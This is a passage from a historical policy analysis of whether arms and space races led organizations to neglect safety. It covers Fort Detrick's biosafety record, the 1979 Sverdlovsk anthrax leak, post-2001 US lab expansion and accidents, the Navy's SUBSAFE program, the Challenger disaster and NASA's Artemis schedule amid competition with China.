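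The division protected the town better than it protected the workers. An Army doctor estimated that 13 to 48 percent of laboratory workers became infected during the war, depending on the organism they studied (Young, 2023, *Pandora's Gamble*). Of 17 workers who caught brucellosis, a disease of cattle and goats, at least nine were permanently disabled or had to leave the service. Cornelia Downs, a bacteriologist who helped lead some of the research, called the work "as dangerous and important as actual combat".

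The comparison with combat suggests that people accepted illness as part of the war effort, but they might have accepted it in peacetime too. Vogel considers Detrick's wartime record normal or even good for its time, because civilian laboratories had outbreaks at least as bad and microbiologists generally regarded infection as part of the job.

Arnold Wedum, a physician and bacteriologist, arrived at Detrick in 1946 and ran its safety division for more than two decades. His staff investigated how ordinary laboratory work infected people, and they promoted ventilated cabinets that kept workers apart from the organisms. Cold War spending paid for this equipment, and budgets for it grew after a 1947 review of the weapons program and again during the Korean War. By 1953 Detrick had 62 cabinets.

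It was also making the work more dangerous. Infections reached their postwar peak in 1951, and a worker died of anthrax that year, the first death at Detrick. Wedum (1953), in *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953*, reported that people were still falling ill in buildings that lacked known safety equipment. The equipment was missing mainly because the engineering division had too few staff to build and install it. He wrote that this left him the "hard choice" of allowing more illness or ordering the work to stop.

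Wedum would let some existing operations continue if a remedy was expected, but he would not accept new hazardous ones without adequate protection. As a result, parts of three planned research programs could not go ahead. He also expected to drop formal training courses in bacteriology unless he got more staff, because new buildings and programs already took up all of his current staff's time. Wedum blamed a shortage of people and did not mention the Soviet Union. The Cold War's influence on the delay in installing equipment is therefore implied, through the extra work it had created.

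By 1960 the obstacle to safer equipment was its cost to the weapons budget. Wedum wrote that using the most protective cabinets everywhere would reduce infections but would have "the undesirable effect of decreasing the funds available for research". Even a simple cabinet cost $1,000 to $3,000, and the sealed kind cost more, at a time when the average American microbiologist earned about $7,000 a year. But Wedum warned that if Detrick worked with more infectious organisms at its current rate of infection, it would have to curtail or stop some projects. He argued that the weapons program needed safety to continue, which contradicts the race argument's premise that safety slows a program down.

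Some of the resistance came from within the laboratories. In a 1959 survey, only 49 percent of Detrick's laboratory workers said their supervisor always encouraged them to report minor accidents. Wedum told safety experts in 1964 that medical researchers were more reluctant than engineers or chemists to let outsiders examine how they worked. Young describes a culture of self-sacrifice among researchers who did not want safety to get in the way of their science. They would probably have resisted safety measures in peacetime too.

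Two more workers died, in 1958 and 1964, but infections fell during the 1960s. Vogel credits the sealed cabinets, which Detrick had finally bought in large enough numbers. Barbeito and Kruse, in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, mention a 1960 report that credited better experimental vaccines. The cabinets and the vaccines probably both helped.

Barbeito and Kruse, who worked at Detrick, also describe how its methods spread. The first biological safety conference, in 1955, had 14 participants from three Army sites, all with secret clearances. From 1957 the organizers added unclassified sessions so civilian safety officers could attend. Detrick's safety staff then numbered 25 to 30, which Barbeito and Kruse call the largest such group ever assembled. Vogel's wartime figure is about three times as high, so either the division had shrunk or the two counts cover different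 jobs.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union was then beginning a massive expansion of its own program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Research described in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) suggests that Soviet leaders increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

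In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, so American and Russian researchers who investigated in 1992 and 1993 had to work from interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of families who had received compensation. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

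They then mapped where the victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 people they could place, 60 had been in a narrow zone about four kilometers long that began at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday, April 2, and at few other times that month. Five of the victims were reservists who had first come to the area for classes that Monday morning. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air on April 2.

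This evidence shows where the anthrax came from but not why it escaped. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and formerly the local Communist Party chief, admitted that the military was responsible, but Dawn notes that he never explained how the leak happened. The best-known explanation comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, now Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency that developed many of the Soviet weapons.

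Alibek wrote that Compound 19 was its military directorate's busiest production plant, with three shifts working around the clock and brief maintenance stops between them. According to the passage quoted in The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, a technician removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note, but the supervisor did not record it in the logbook. The next shift started the machines without a filter.

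The schedule Alibek describes is the main evidence of production pressure, but it is weak evidence. He was not there and heard the story from colleagues. He dates the leak to the evening of March 30, which does not fit the infections among reservists who arrived three days later and went home each evening. Even if he is right about the filter, the cause may not have been production pressure. He suggests that the supervisor was tired or in a hurry to get home, and he does not mention a quota. Continuous production left little time to catch such a mistake, but that does not show that anyone gave up a precaution to produce more anthrax.

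There is slightly better evidence that the army spent less on containment than it could have. In *Biohazard*, Alibek recalls showing two senior officials around a Biopreparat plant in 1981. The general who ran the army's biological program joked about all the glass separating the workers from the germs and said his own plants didn't need it. The other official, from the Party's Central Committee, replied that the general might have avoided Sverdlovsk if they had used it. Alibek witnessed this exchange himself, but he worked for the army's main competitor for funds, and neither official mentioned the United States.

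The accident slowed the program only briefly. Party officials suspended production at Sverdlovsk, but Alibek writes that pressure to make more weapons was growing by the month and that few senior officials understood the special hazards of making them. In 1981 Leonid Brezhnev ordered the anthrax equipment moved to a site in Kazakhstan, where Alibek soon became director.

Sverdlovsk is at most a weak case of implied influence. Secrecy is a better-supported cause of the weak oversight, because the plant violated a treaty and any outside inspection would have exposed the violation. Secrecy also made the accident harder to learn from. Some American scientists doubted the US government's accusation for years, partly because, as the National Security Archive notes, a leak could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

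### New laboratories after the anthrax letters

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds much of the country's research on dangerous germs, said the anthrax attacks had exposed a shortage of high-containment laboratories for developing vaccines and treatments.

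These laboratories come in two grades. Biosafety level 3 is for organisms that can spread through the air and may kill, such as anthrax, and level 4 is for the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola, for which there may be no vaccine or treatment. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) counted 15 level-4 laboratories, including at least one still being planned, up from five before the attacks, but nobody knew how many level-3 laboratories there were.

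Federal spending on biodefense rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year, and totaled more than $50 billion over the following decade. These figures include some general public health programs. No comparable total exists for oversight, training and inspection, partly because laboratories pay for much of their safety work out of research grants and overhead.

Officials justified the spending by citing urgent threats from both terrorists and hostile states. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush asked for almost $6 billion for vaccines and treatments because "we must act before the dangers are upon us". In the same speech he accused Iraq of failing to account for material that could produce thousands of liters of anthrax. American inspectors later found no such stockpile. Bush was asking for more research and did not suggest putting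 off safety work.

Congress even tightened some of the rules. A 2002 law required every facility that held listed dangerous organisms, known as select agents, to register with the government, and it limited who could handle the organisms. The program aimed to inspect each facility once in every three-year registration period, but nothing required it to do so.

GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they kept track of the new laboratories. Several needed to know how many there were and where, but none knew, and none was responsible for judging the combined risk. Experts told GAO that human error creates some risk in any such laboratory, so more laboratories meant more risk, particularly when the staff were new. If the number of laboratories triples, the accident rate at each one must fall by two-thirds to keep the total number of accidents the same. Without a count of laboratories, officials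 could not check whether this was happening.

GAO repeated its warning for years. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) called for a national oversight strategy, and GAO testified the next day that a single responsible body could ensure the country had as many of these laboratories as it needed and no more. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* contrasted the American system with Britain's, where a new high-containment laboratory needed approval or a license from a central body. Research Professional News' *Containment labs need standards, GAO says* (2013) reported that GAO still found no national standards and thought their absence might matter more as budgets shrank.

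The next year GAO described oversight as fragmented and self-policing. It found that the expansion had followed each agency's own mission and the funding Congress approved, with no government-wide strategy, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In 2016 GAO reviewed the written safety policies of eight departments and 15 agencies and found that five departments and nine agencies lacked at least one basic element, such as rules for training, inspections or reporting accidents.

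The fear of attack explains why the laboratories multiplied so quickly. It doesn't fully explain why oversight lagged for more than a decade, since registering and inspecting laboratories would have cost little compared with building them and would not have delayed most research. GAO's findings suggest that divided responsibility was the main cause. This is a weak case of implied influence, because the threat gave officials a strong reason to build laboratories but less reason to appoint someone to oversee them. HSToday reported that agencies had carried out many of GAO's laboratory safety recommendations since 2008, although others remained open.

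### What went wrong in the laboratories

The clearest link between urgency and an accident came after the anthrax letters, when the Army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick, had to test many suspicious samples. An internal report described by The Washington Times (2006) found that spores had probably escaped from containment areas several times in 2001 and 2002 as workers hurried to keep up, and that some of their practices were sloppy. Nobody became infected. Haste was not the laboratory's only problem, however. Los Angeles Times' *Biodefense Lab on the Defensive* reported that it had lost or misplaced dozens of samples during the 1980s and 1990s.

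The most embarrassing accidents happened more than a decade later. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also helps to regulate other laboratories, handled anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead. The following month, the CDC disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu. It stopped shipping dangerous organisms while it reviewed its procedures. Also that July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

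In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax labeled as dead. Some of it went to Virginia, according to 13News Now's *Inside America's secretive biolabs*. Investigators eventually counted 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015.

| Accident | Consequence | Main causes that investigators found |
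|---|---|---|
| Fort Detrick, 2001–2002 | Anthrax spores outside containment areas, no infections | Sloppy practices during a rush of samples |
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | Dozens of staff possibly exposed, no illness | No approved written plan for the work |
| CDC bird flu, 2014 | Contaminated sample sent to another laboratory, no human infections | An overworked scientist hurried, and staff were slow to report the error |
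| Dugway anthrax, disclosed 2015 | Live anthrax sent to 194 recipients, no illness | Weak standards for checking that samples were dead, and complacent managers |

None of these investigations blamed competition with another country. The CDC scientist was under pressure to finish flu work and hurrying to a staff meeting. The Dugway shipments went on for over a decade without anyone noticing, so haste is a poor explanation for them. They fit the pattern GAO had described, in which laboratories largely checked their own work.

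American laboratories reported nearly 400 accidents with dangerous organisms and toxins over seven years, according to Scientific American's *Nearly 400 Accidents with Dangerous Pathogens and Biotoxins Reported in U.S. Labs*. That is more than one a week, but many such reports involve minor spills or lost samples that harm nobody. The number also can't show whether safety was getting better or worse, because nobody knew how much work the laboratories did and reporting rules had recently become stricter.

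The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters had come from a flask at the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick and that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had mailed them. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask but could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from. GAO later criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he was guilty.

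If the FBI was right, the attack that justified building new laboratories came from an existing one. Building more laboratories would then have increased the number of people able to carry out a similar attack, although the background checks introduced after 2001 made each of them less likely to do so.

### The case for the research

Defenders of biodefense research argue that it prevents more harm than it causes. Natural epidemics will happen whether or not anyone builds a biological weapon, and the same vaccines and treatments work against both. In 2022, for example, health workers fought mpox with a smallpox vaccine that American biodefense money had helped develop. High-containment laboratories are also a form of safety spending, because they give scientists who study dangerous organisms more protection than an ordinary laboratory would.

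Safety inside the best laboratories improved as well. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facility* (2010) found that equipment and procedures had steadily improved as laboratories multiplied, and that infections at the Army's laboratory and elsewhere had fallen significantly. This is good evidence that safety can improve during an expansion. It is weaker evidence about inexperienced laboratories, the ones that worried GAO's experts. When the council reviewed the Army's plans for another building at Fort Detrick, it accepted that the goal was to reduce risk to a manageable level rather than eliminate it, but still found the plans insufficiently robust, according to Scientific American.

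The benefits and risks of this research are hard to compare because they depend on rare events. A vaccine could save millions of lives in a pandemic, but a contagious virus that escaped from a laboratory could also start one. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, which limited the harm at Sverdlovsk and probably at Dugway too. The difficulty of comparing benefits and risks makes it uncertain how much research to do and with which organisms, but it doesn't justify leaving laboratories uncounted. Most of GAO's proposals would have allowed the research to continue.

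### China and the money for biosafety

By 2025 the rival in these debates was China. In April of that year the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, warned that China was moving ahead and that the United States had about three years to respond. Like Sergei Korolev's appeals for the Soviet Moon rocket, the warning was mainly a request for more money, and the commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years. It did not propose weaker precautions for dangerous germs, and it asked Congress to promote safe and secure research. It did want simpler regulation for familiar biotechnology products, which a critic could regard as a race argument against safety.

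A month later, President Donald Trump used China to argue for more caution. His executive order of May 5, 2025, ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Such research could make a germ more contagious or deadly. The order also paused this research in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy, and threatened violators with the loss of federal grants for up to five years. Trump still wanted the United States to lead the world in biotechnology, but he evidently did not think competition with China required the country to continue its riskiest experiments.

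The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they missed the deadline. It also provided no money for everyday precautions such as inspectors and training, since only Congress can appropriate funds. The government was willing to halt research over safety, however. The week before the order, NIH had stopped work at one of its own high-containment laboratories at Fort Detrick, citing staff conduct that had damaged the safety culture there.

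Whether being careful puts the United States at a disadvantage depends on how careful other countries are, and there is little good evidence about that. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* compared ten components of the American rules with the published rules of other members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China. It did not examine how well any of those countries enforced their rules. A country with strict rules may still run careless laboratories, as the United States did at Dugway. GAO has also pointed out since its 2009 report that the United States has not chosen a single body to do the planning and oversight that GAO recommended.

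The most direct recent threat to biosafety funding was a cap on grant overhead that had nothing to do with China. Universities pay for their biosafety officers, waste disposal and building maintenance largely from the overhead that federal grants allow. In February 2025 NIH announced that it would cap this overhead at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs, well below what many universities received. Its stated reason was thrift, much like the reason Wedum gave in 1960 for not buying more cabinets: it wanted as much money as possible to go to research instead of administration. Federal courts blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. If the cap had taken effect, universities would have had to find other money for biosafety or do less of it.

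## Two comparison cases: nuclear submarines and the Space Shuttle

The claim that races make organizations neglect safety doesn't explain cuts without a race, such as the proposed cap on grant overhead, or races in which safety spending rose. Two American programs seem to partly fit these descriptions. The Navy created a strict safety program for its submarines during the Cold War, but it also postponed safety work on a submarine that later sank. NASA lost most of its safety staff after it had won the race to the Moon, but it was still competing for launch customers.

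### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for either to overrule him. He personally interviewed the officers who would operate his reactors. His organization both built the reactors and judged whether they were safe, so its oversight wasn't independent. But Rickover had unusual freedom from the admirals who wanted more submarines at sea.

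Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, estimated that Western naval reactors had operated for a combined 4,100 years by 1994, 3,600 of them in American vessels, and found no reactor accidents. The only American reactor problem he accepted as real was a small coolant leak that the crew could repair at sea. After NASA lost a second Space Shuttle in 2003, Congress asked Bowman, then director of the American naval reactor program, to describe the program's safety culture (Bowman 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*).

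### The loss of Thresher

Other parts of the submarines did not get the same care. USS Thresher, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving submarines, sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy had no real guide to submarine safety at the time, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships.

The exact cause of Thresher's sinking is unknown. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard visit, workers used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, but only where this would not delay the ship. About 20 were substandard, which implied that the submarine might have more than 400 bad joints. One or more probably failed and flooded the engine room. Seawater then shorted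 out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the pipes.

The Navy clearly put the schedule ahead of safety when it limited testing. Sullivan does not say what made the schedule urgent, so the evidence that the Soviet threat influenced the inspection is weak.

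### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and less than two months later it created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The program has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the crew can bring it back to the surface if flooding starts. Other programs cover fires, weapons and reactors. As Sullivan described it, certification has five main steps:

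1. The Navy writes the safety requirements into the contract for building or overhauling the submarine.
2. Workers document and sign for each relevant part, weld and test. Without these records the Navy cannot certify the submarine, however good the work was.
3. Independent reviewers check the records, and auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment.
4. The program manager presents the evidence to a senior official, alongside representatives of the engineering authority and the safety office. Any of them can stop the process until the Navy has resolved a problem.
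5. The submarine goes through sea trials, and officials review the evidence again before allowing it to operate without restrictions.

The engineering authority and safety office do not answer to the program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule. But all three belong to the same Navy command, so their independence from the manager is limited.

By 1967 the Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE and expected to need at least $200 million more, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. Shipyards had to examine and repair piping in more than 80 submarines. A Navy study of the period found that the average submarine spent about 40 percent of its time in overhaul, though this included ordinary maintenance. The Navy also gave up performance, since a submarine without full certification could not dive to its designed depth.

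SUBSAFE took submarines out of service, so it is consistent with the premise that safety slows a program down. But the United States did not lose its lead as a result. In 1968 the Soviet Navy still relied heavily on old diesel submarines that were no match for the American nuclear ones.

### Scorpion and the pressure to defer

USS Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE. The submarine was being overhauled when the program began, but the shipyard was not authorized to install emergency shutoff valves for seawater. The Navy also rejected and disconnected the emergency system the yard had built for blowing the ballast tanks. Both jobs were put off until the next overhaul.

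By then the Navy was looking for ways to shorten overhauls. A squadron commander had warned in March 1966 that their length was a source of "acute political embarrassment". That summer the Navy's top officer, Admiral David McDonald, chose Scorpion to test a shorter overhaul. In *Submiss*, Bradley (1999) calls it the cheapest overhaul in the history of American nuclear submarines. It cost $3.2 million, compared with more than $20 million for a standard one, and $2.3 million of that went to refueling and altering the reactor. The Navy postponed the two missing systems again, and in April 1968 it did not expect to certify Scorpion fully until 1974.

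In September 1967, McDonald's successor, Thomas Moorer, wrote to a congressman that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes required the Navy to defer safety work so that submarines spent less time in overhaul. According to an internal report, deferral also freed shipyards to finish new submarines. Bradley attributes this pressure to competition with the Soviet Union and the war in Vietnam. Moorer did not name the Soviet Union in his letter, so this is a case of implied influence, but it is among the strongest because the head of the Navy wrote that operations could take priority over safety work.

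Whether the missing equipment mattered is less clear. The court of inquiry could not determine why Scorpion sank, but it concluded that the lack of full SUBSAFE work was not the reason, and Sullivan told Congress the same. Some experts suspected one of the submarine's own torpedoes, and others suspected a battery explosion. Bradley thinks flooding through the trash disposal unit may have started a chain of failures that the crew of a fully equipped submarine could have survived. He notes that the court apparently never considered crew members' letters complaining about the submarine's condition. The Navy quietly dropped the shorter overhauls after the loss.

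SUBSAFE's later record is much better. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only Scorpion. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years. The comparison makes the program look somewhat more effective than it was, because many of the earlier losses involved older and cruder submarines.

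Standards also slipped without any obvious pressure from the Soviet Union. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that people had become complacent because of past success and had begun treating requirements as goals. The Navy had set up a separate safety and quality office in September 1985 to strengthen enforcement. By 2003, Sullivan's main worry was that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee the work properly.

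### The Soviet fleet

The Soviet Navy was in the same race and had far more reactor accidents. The best known happened on July 4, 1961, aboard K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. A pipe cracked in the cooling system of one of its two reactors, and the fuel began to overheat. Crew members in gas masks and raincoats built a new cooling system in the reactor compartment from spare piping and the drinking water supply. The new system worked, but at least eight of them died of radiation exposure. Some estimates of the eventual death toll are as high as 30.

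Some of Ølgaard's sources said that the builders had left out an emergency cooling system because installing it would have delayed the submarine. If so, they gave up safety to save time on a weapon meant to threaten the United States. Another source said that the system was there but failed. The crack itself probably came from an earlier test, when broken gauges allowed the pressure to reach about twice the design limit. The captain did not report the mistake, so nobody made the necessary repairs. Reluctance to admit a fault therefore mattered at least as much as haste.

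Ølgaard counted 16 Soviet and Russian reactor accidents in 7,700 reactor-years. At the same rate, Western reactors would have had eight or nine accidents, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 5,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Secrecy might explain part of it, as Ølgaard warned that the US Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity. The gap was narrower for severe accidents of all kinds, including sinkings. The Soviet fleet had three to four times as many of these per reactor-year, though the difference per submarine was larger because most Soviet submarines had two reactors.

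Rushed construction explains some of the early accidents better than the later ones. Five of the 16 were uncontrolled chain reactions, and all five happened while the reactor was shut down. In February 1965, for example, workers refueling K-11 lifted the reactor's lid too high and pulled out the control rods attached to it. They had no working neutron detectors, and nobody had marked the height limit correctly. Another of the five happened during refueling near Vladivostok in 1985. Ølgaard attributed all five to human error and inadequate instruments.

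Design was a problem too. Nine accidents involved a loss of cooling, and four of those were in reactors cooled by liquid metal, which could solidify if it got too cold. A 1968 accident on K-27, one of the submarines with these reactors, killed nine people and injured 83, according to Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events*. Fires were more common still and sank three Soviet submarines. One was Komsomolets, lost in April 1989. It had gone on operational patrols even though it was a prototype, according to the CIA's *The Komsomolets Disaster*. This suggests that the navy wanted it in service quickly, but it does not show that haste caused the fire.

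Secrecy made it harder to learn from any of these accidents. Most specialists knew little about the 1985 accident for more than 30 years. When the environmental group Bellona (2003) asked the Russian navy about accidents on Soviet submarines, the navy's commander acknowledged only the accident on K-19, which had recently been the subject of a Hollywood film.

Both navies faced the same rivalry, so the race alone cannot explain why their safety records were so different. It may still have affected the Soviet navy more, because the first American nuclear submarine went to sea about three years before the first Soviet one, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues the team that is behind has to take more risk to win. But the Soviet navy's poor instruments, weak training and habit of concealment would have been dangerous even without an American lead.

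### NASA after the Moon race

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that cold weather might stop the O-rings from working. Managers at the company and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center went ahead anyway.

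By then NASA had about 500 safety, reliability and quality professionals, 71 percent fewer than in 1970, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). That implies a loss of roughly 1,200 people. NASA's whole workforce had shrunk by only about 39 percent, from 36,000 to 22,000, though the committee does not give exact years for those figures.

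The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on Shuttle safety and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the safety staff was shrinking even as the Shuttle flew more often.

NASA told the House committee that it had made the cuts because it had ended some in-house flight programs and moved some of the work to other parts of its centers. The Rogers Commission thought managers had expected "routine" Shuttle flights to need less safety work. Neither mentioned the Soviet Union in explaining the cuts.

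Budgets and promises about the launch rate added to the pressure. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, mainly to reduce the cost of each one, but the Shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Congress and the White House wanted it to carry most of the non-communist world's payloads at an "internationally competitive" price. This was a race of sorts for customers, and the committee said it caused a shift toward productivity at the expense of safety. Among the other causes, thrift is the closest match for this case.

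Shuttle contracts also rewarded low costs more than safety. The company that prepared Shuttles for launch could earn an incentive fee of up to 14 percent of the contract's value, mostly for low costs but also for successful missions. A separate award that covered its safety record was worth at most 1 percent. Thiokol was eligible for an incentive fee of about $75 million despite more than 25 cases of damaged or leaking O-rings. One of its engineers told the committee that a short-term fix would probably have delayed deliveries by a month or two.

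A larger safety staff might have noticed the danger. Only one of the first nine Shuttle flights had O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed, but more than half of the next 16 did, and nobody in the safety program analyzed the trend. The House committee, however, thought the main failure was that senior managers at NASA and Thiokol already had plenty of information about the joint and did not act on it. One of the damaging decisions came from the safety director at NASA's Johnson Space Center, who in 1983 proposed a change that stopped the project offices from reporting many safety problems to the Shuttle's program managers.

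### Authority and money

The Navy and NASA differed most clearly in what a safety official could do about a problem.

| | Submarines under SUBSAFE | Shuttle before Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Who safety staff answered to | Officials separate from the program manager | At Marshall and Kennedy, the managers whose work they checked |
| Power to stop | The safety office could halt certification | No safety representative took part in the final launch decisions |
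| Proof required | Signed records of the work and tests | A quality representative signed off on O-ring tests that nobody had performed |

Independent authority alone did not prevent accidents. The advisory panel that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire apparently never examined the booster joint. After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office that reported directly to its administrator, but it still lost Columbia and seven more astronauts in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that constraints on the agency had contributed to both accidents, and that the White House and Congress shared responsibility for them.

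SUBSAFE had similar trouble when resources ran short. Its rules could keep an uncertified submarine out of deep water, but they could not make the Navy's leaders fund certification or set aside shipyard time for it. Scorpion's overhaul shows that officials can postpone the work a safety program requires while leaving its standards in place.

Two programs are too few to establish how much authority or funding matters, and these two also differed in other ways. The Navy had dozens of submarines and could learn from thousands of dives, while NASA had flown the Shuttle only a few dozen times. The Navy could also reduce risk by limiting an uncertified submarine's depth while keeping it in service. NASA had no similar option for the Shuttle, which either launched or stayed on the ground.

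## The return to the Moon and the race with China

NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, and China aims to do so by 2030. In September 2025, NASA's acting head told employees that safety could sometimes be "the enemy of making progress". The agency lost thousands of staff around that time, mainly because the Trump administration wanted a smaller government. The acting head's successor, who also talks of a race with China, added a test flight before the landing.

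NASA calls its program Artemis. The Space Launch System rocket sends astronauts toward the Moon in the Orion capsule. To land, they will transfer in lunar orbit to a lander built by SpaceX or Blue Origin. These landers must refuel in space with extremely cold propellants, and nobody had demonstrated this kind of refueling by October 2026.

| Mission | Plan in September 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
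|---|---|---|
| Artemis II | Crewed flight around the Moon, February 2026 at the earliest | Flew in April 2026 |
| Artemis III | Moon landing in mid-2027 | Docking practice in Earth orbit, planned for mid-2027 |
| Artemis IV | A later landing | First landing, planned for 2028 |
| Chinese landing | By 2030 | By 2030 |

*Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reports that Artemis III is about three months behind schedule and that summer 2027 is the "best-case scenario".

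### Duffy's remark about safety

On September 3, 2025, Jim Bridenstine, who ran NASA during Donald Trump's first term, told a Senate committee it was "highly unlikely that we will land on the Moon before China". He blamed the SpaceX lander, which might need dozens of refueling flights. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary and NASA's acting administrator, told a staff meeting the next day that the testimony had made him angry, and promised that NASA would beat China and do it safely (*Go faster, somehow*, The Space Review, 2025).

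Duffy also told staff that NASA was, and should be, "safety driven". But he said that "sometimes we can let safety be the enemy of making progress" and that the agency had to "take some leaps". He said there was always a balance, but NASA could not choose to do nothing out of fear of any risk.

These remarks contain every premise of the race argument, but the conclusion is vague because Duffy did not name a test to skip or a safety budget to cut. China may not have been the main reason for his remark about safety. Cowing (2025), in *NASA Briefed Employees This Morning (Audio)*, thought it echoed the Department of Transportation, which Duffy also led, so Duffy may have been expressing a general impatience with caution.

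Duffy's best-known decision about the schedule was his October 20 announcement that he would open SpaceX's lander contract to competitors and take whichever lander could "get us there first". The Space Review's *The (possibly) great lunar lander race* (2025) notes that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, had warned a month earlier that SpaceX could be years late. He was asking for speed, but a second lander could also make NASA less tempted to fly one that wasn't ready.

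Duffy left the job in December, and none of his known decisions removed a safety measure because of China. If such a decision came to light, his remark would be good evidence of stated influence.

### Using China to ask for money

The Trump administration asked Congress to cut NASA's budget for fiscal year 2026 from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Duffy: "I'll Be Damned" If U.S. Doesn't Beat China Back to the Moon* (2025). Duffy told staff that the smaller amount was enough because exploration would get more money while other work got less. Congress instead gave the agency about $24.4 billion in January 2026.

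Several politicians cited competition with China to argue for more spending. Senator Ted Cruz opened the September hearing by declaring a new space race, and he took credit for adding nearly $10 billion for NASA to a separate budget law. At a House Science Committee hearing, *Step by Step* (2025), Representative Valerie Foushee argued that the threat of mass firings would hurt NASA's chances of reaching the Moon before China. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Haridopolos, also wanted to beat China, but for far less than Apollo had cost.

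Companies could profit from the argument too. In October 2025 Bridenstine called for something like a crash program to build a new lander, using a Cold War law that lets the government order companies to put that work first. SpaceX replied that he was a paid lobbyist trying to win billions for his clients. SpaceX had its own contract to protect, and most of Bridenstine's clients had little to do with lunar landers. Still, the dispute shows why appeals to the Chinese threat need to be checked for self-interest, just as Sergei Korolev's appeals to the American threat do.

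Jared Isaacman, who succeeded Duffy, testified on the 2027 budget that rivals were challenging America in space but that "throwing more money at the problem" was not the answer. The administration's 2027 request again proposed cutting NASA's science programs by 47 percent, though the administration had settled much of the request before Isaacman took office.

### Staff cuts and safety oversight

Congress restored most of the money, but many employees had already gone. Nearly 4,000 people were leaving through the administration's government-wide resignation program. In its annual report for 2025, the safety panel wrote that people had left "at a rate not seen in years". It expected a workforce of roughly 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ. These totals don't show how many of those who left had worked on safety.

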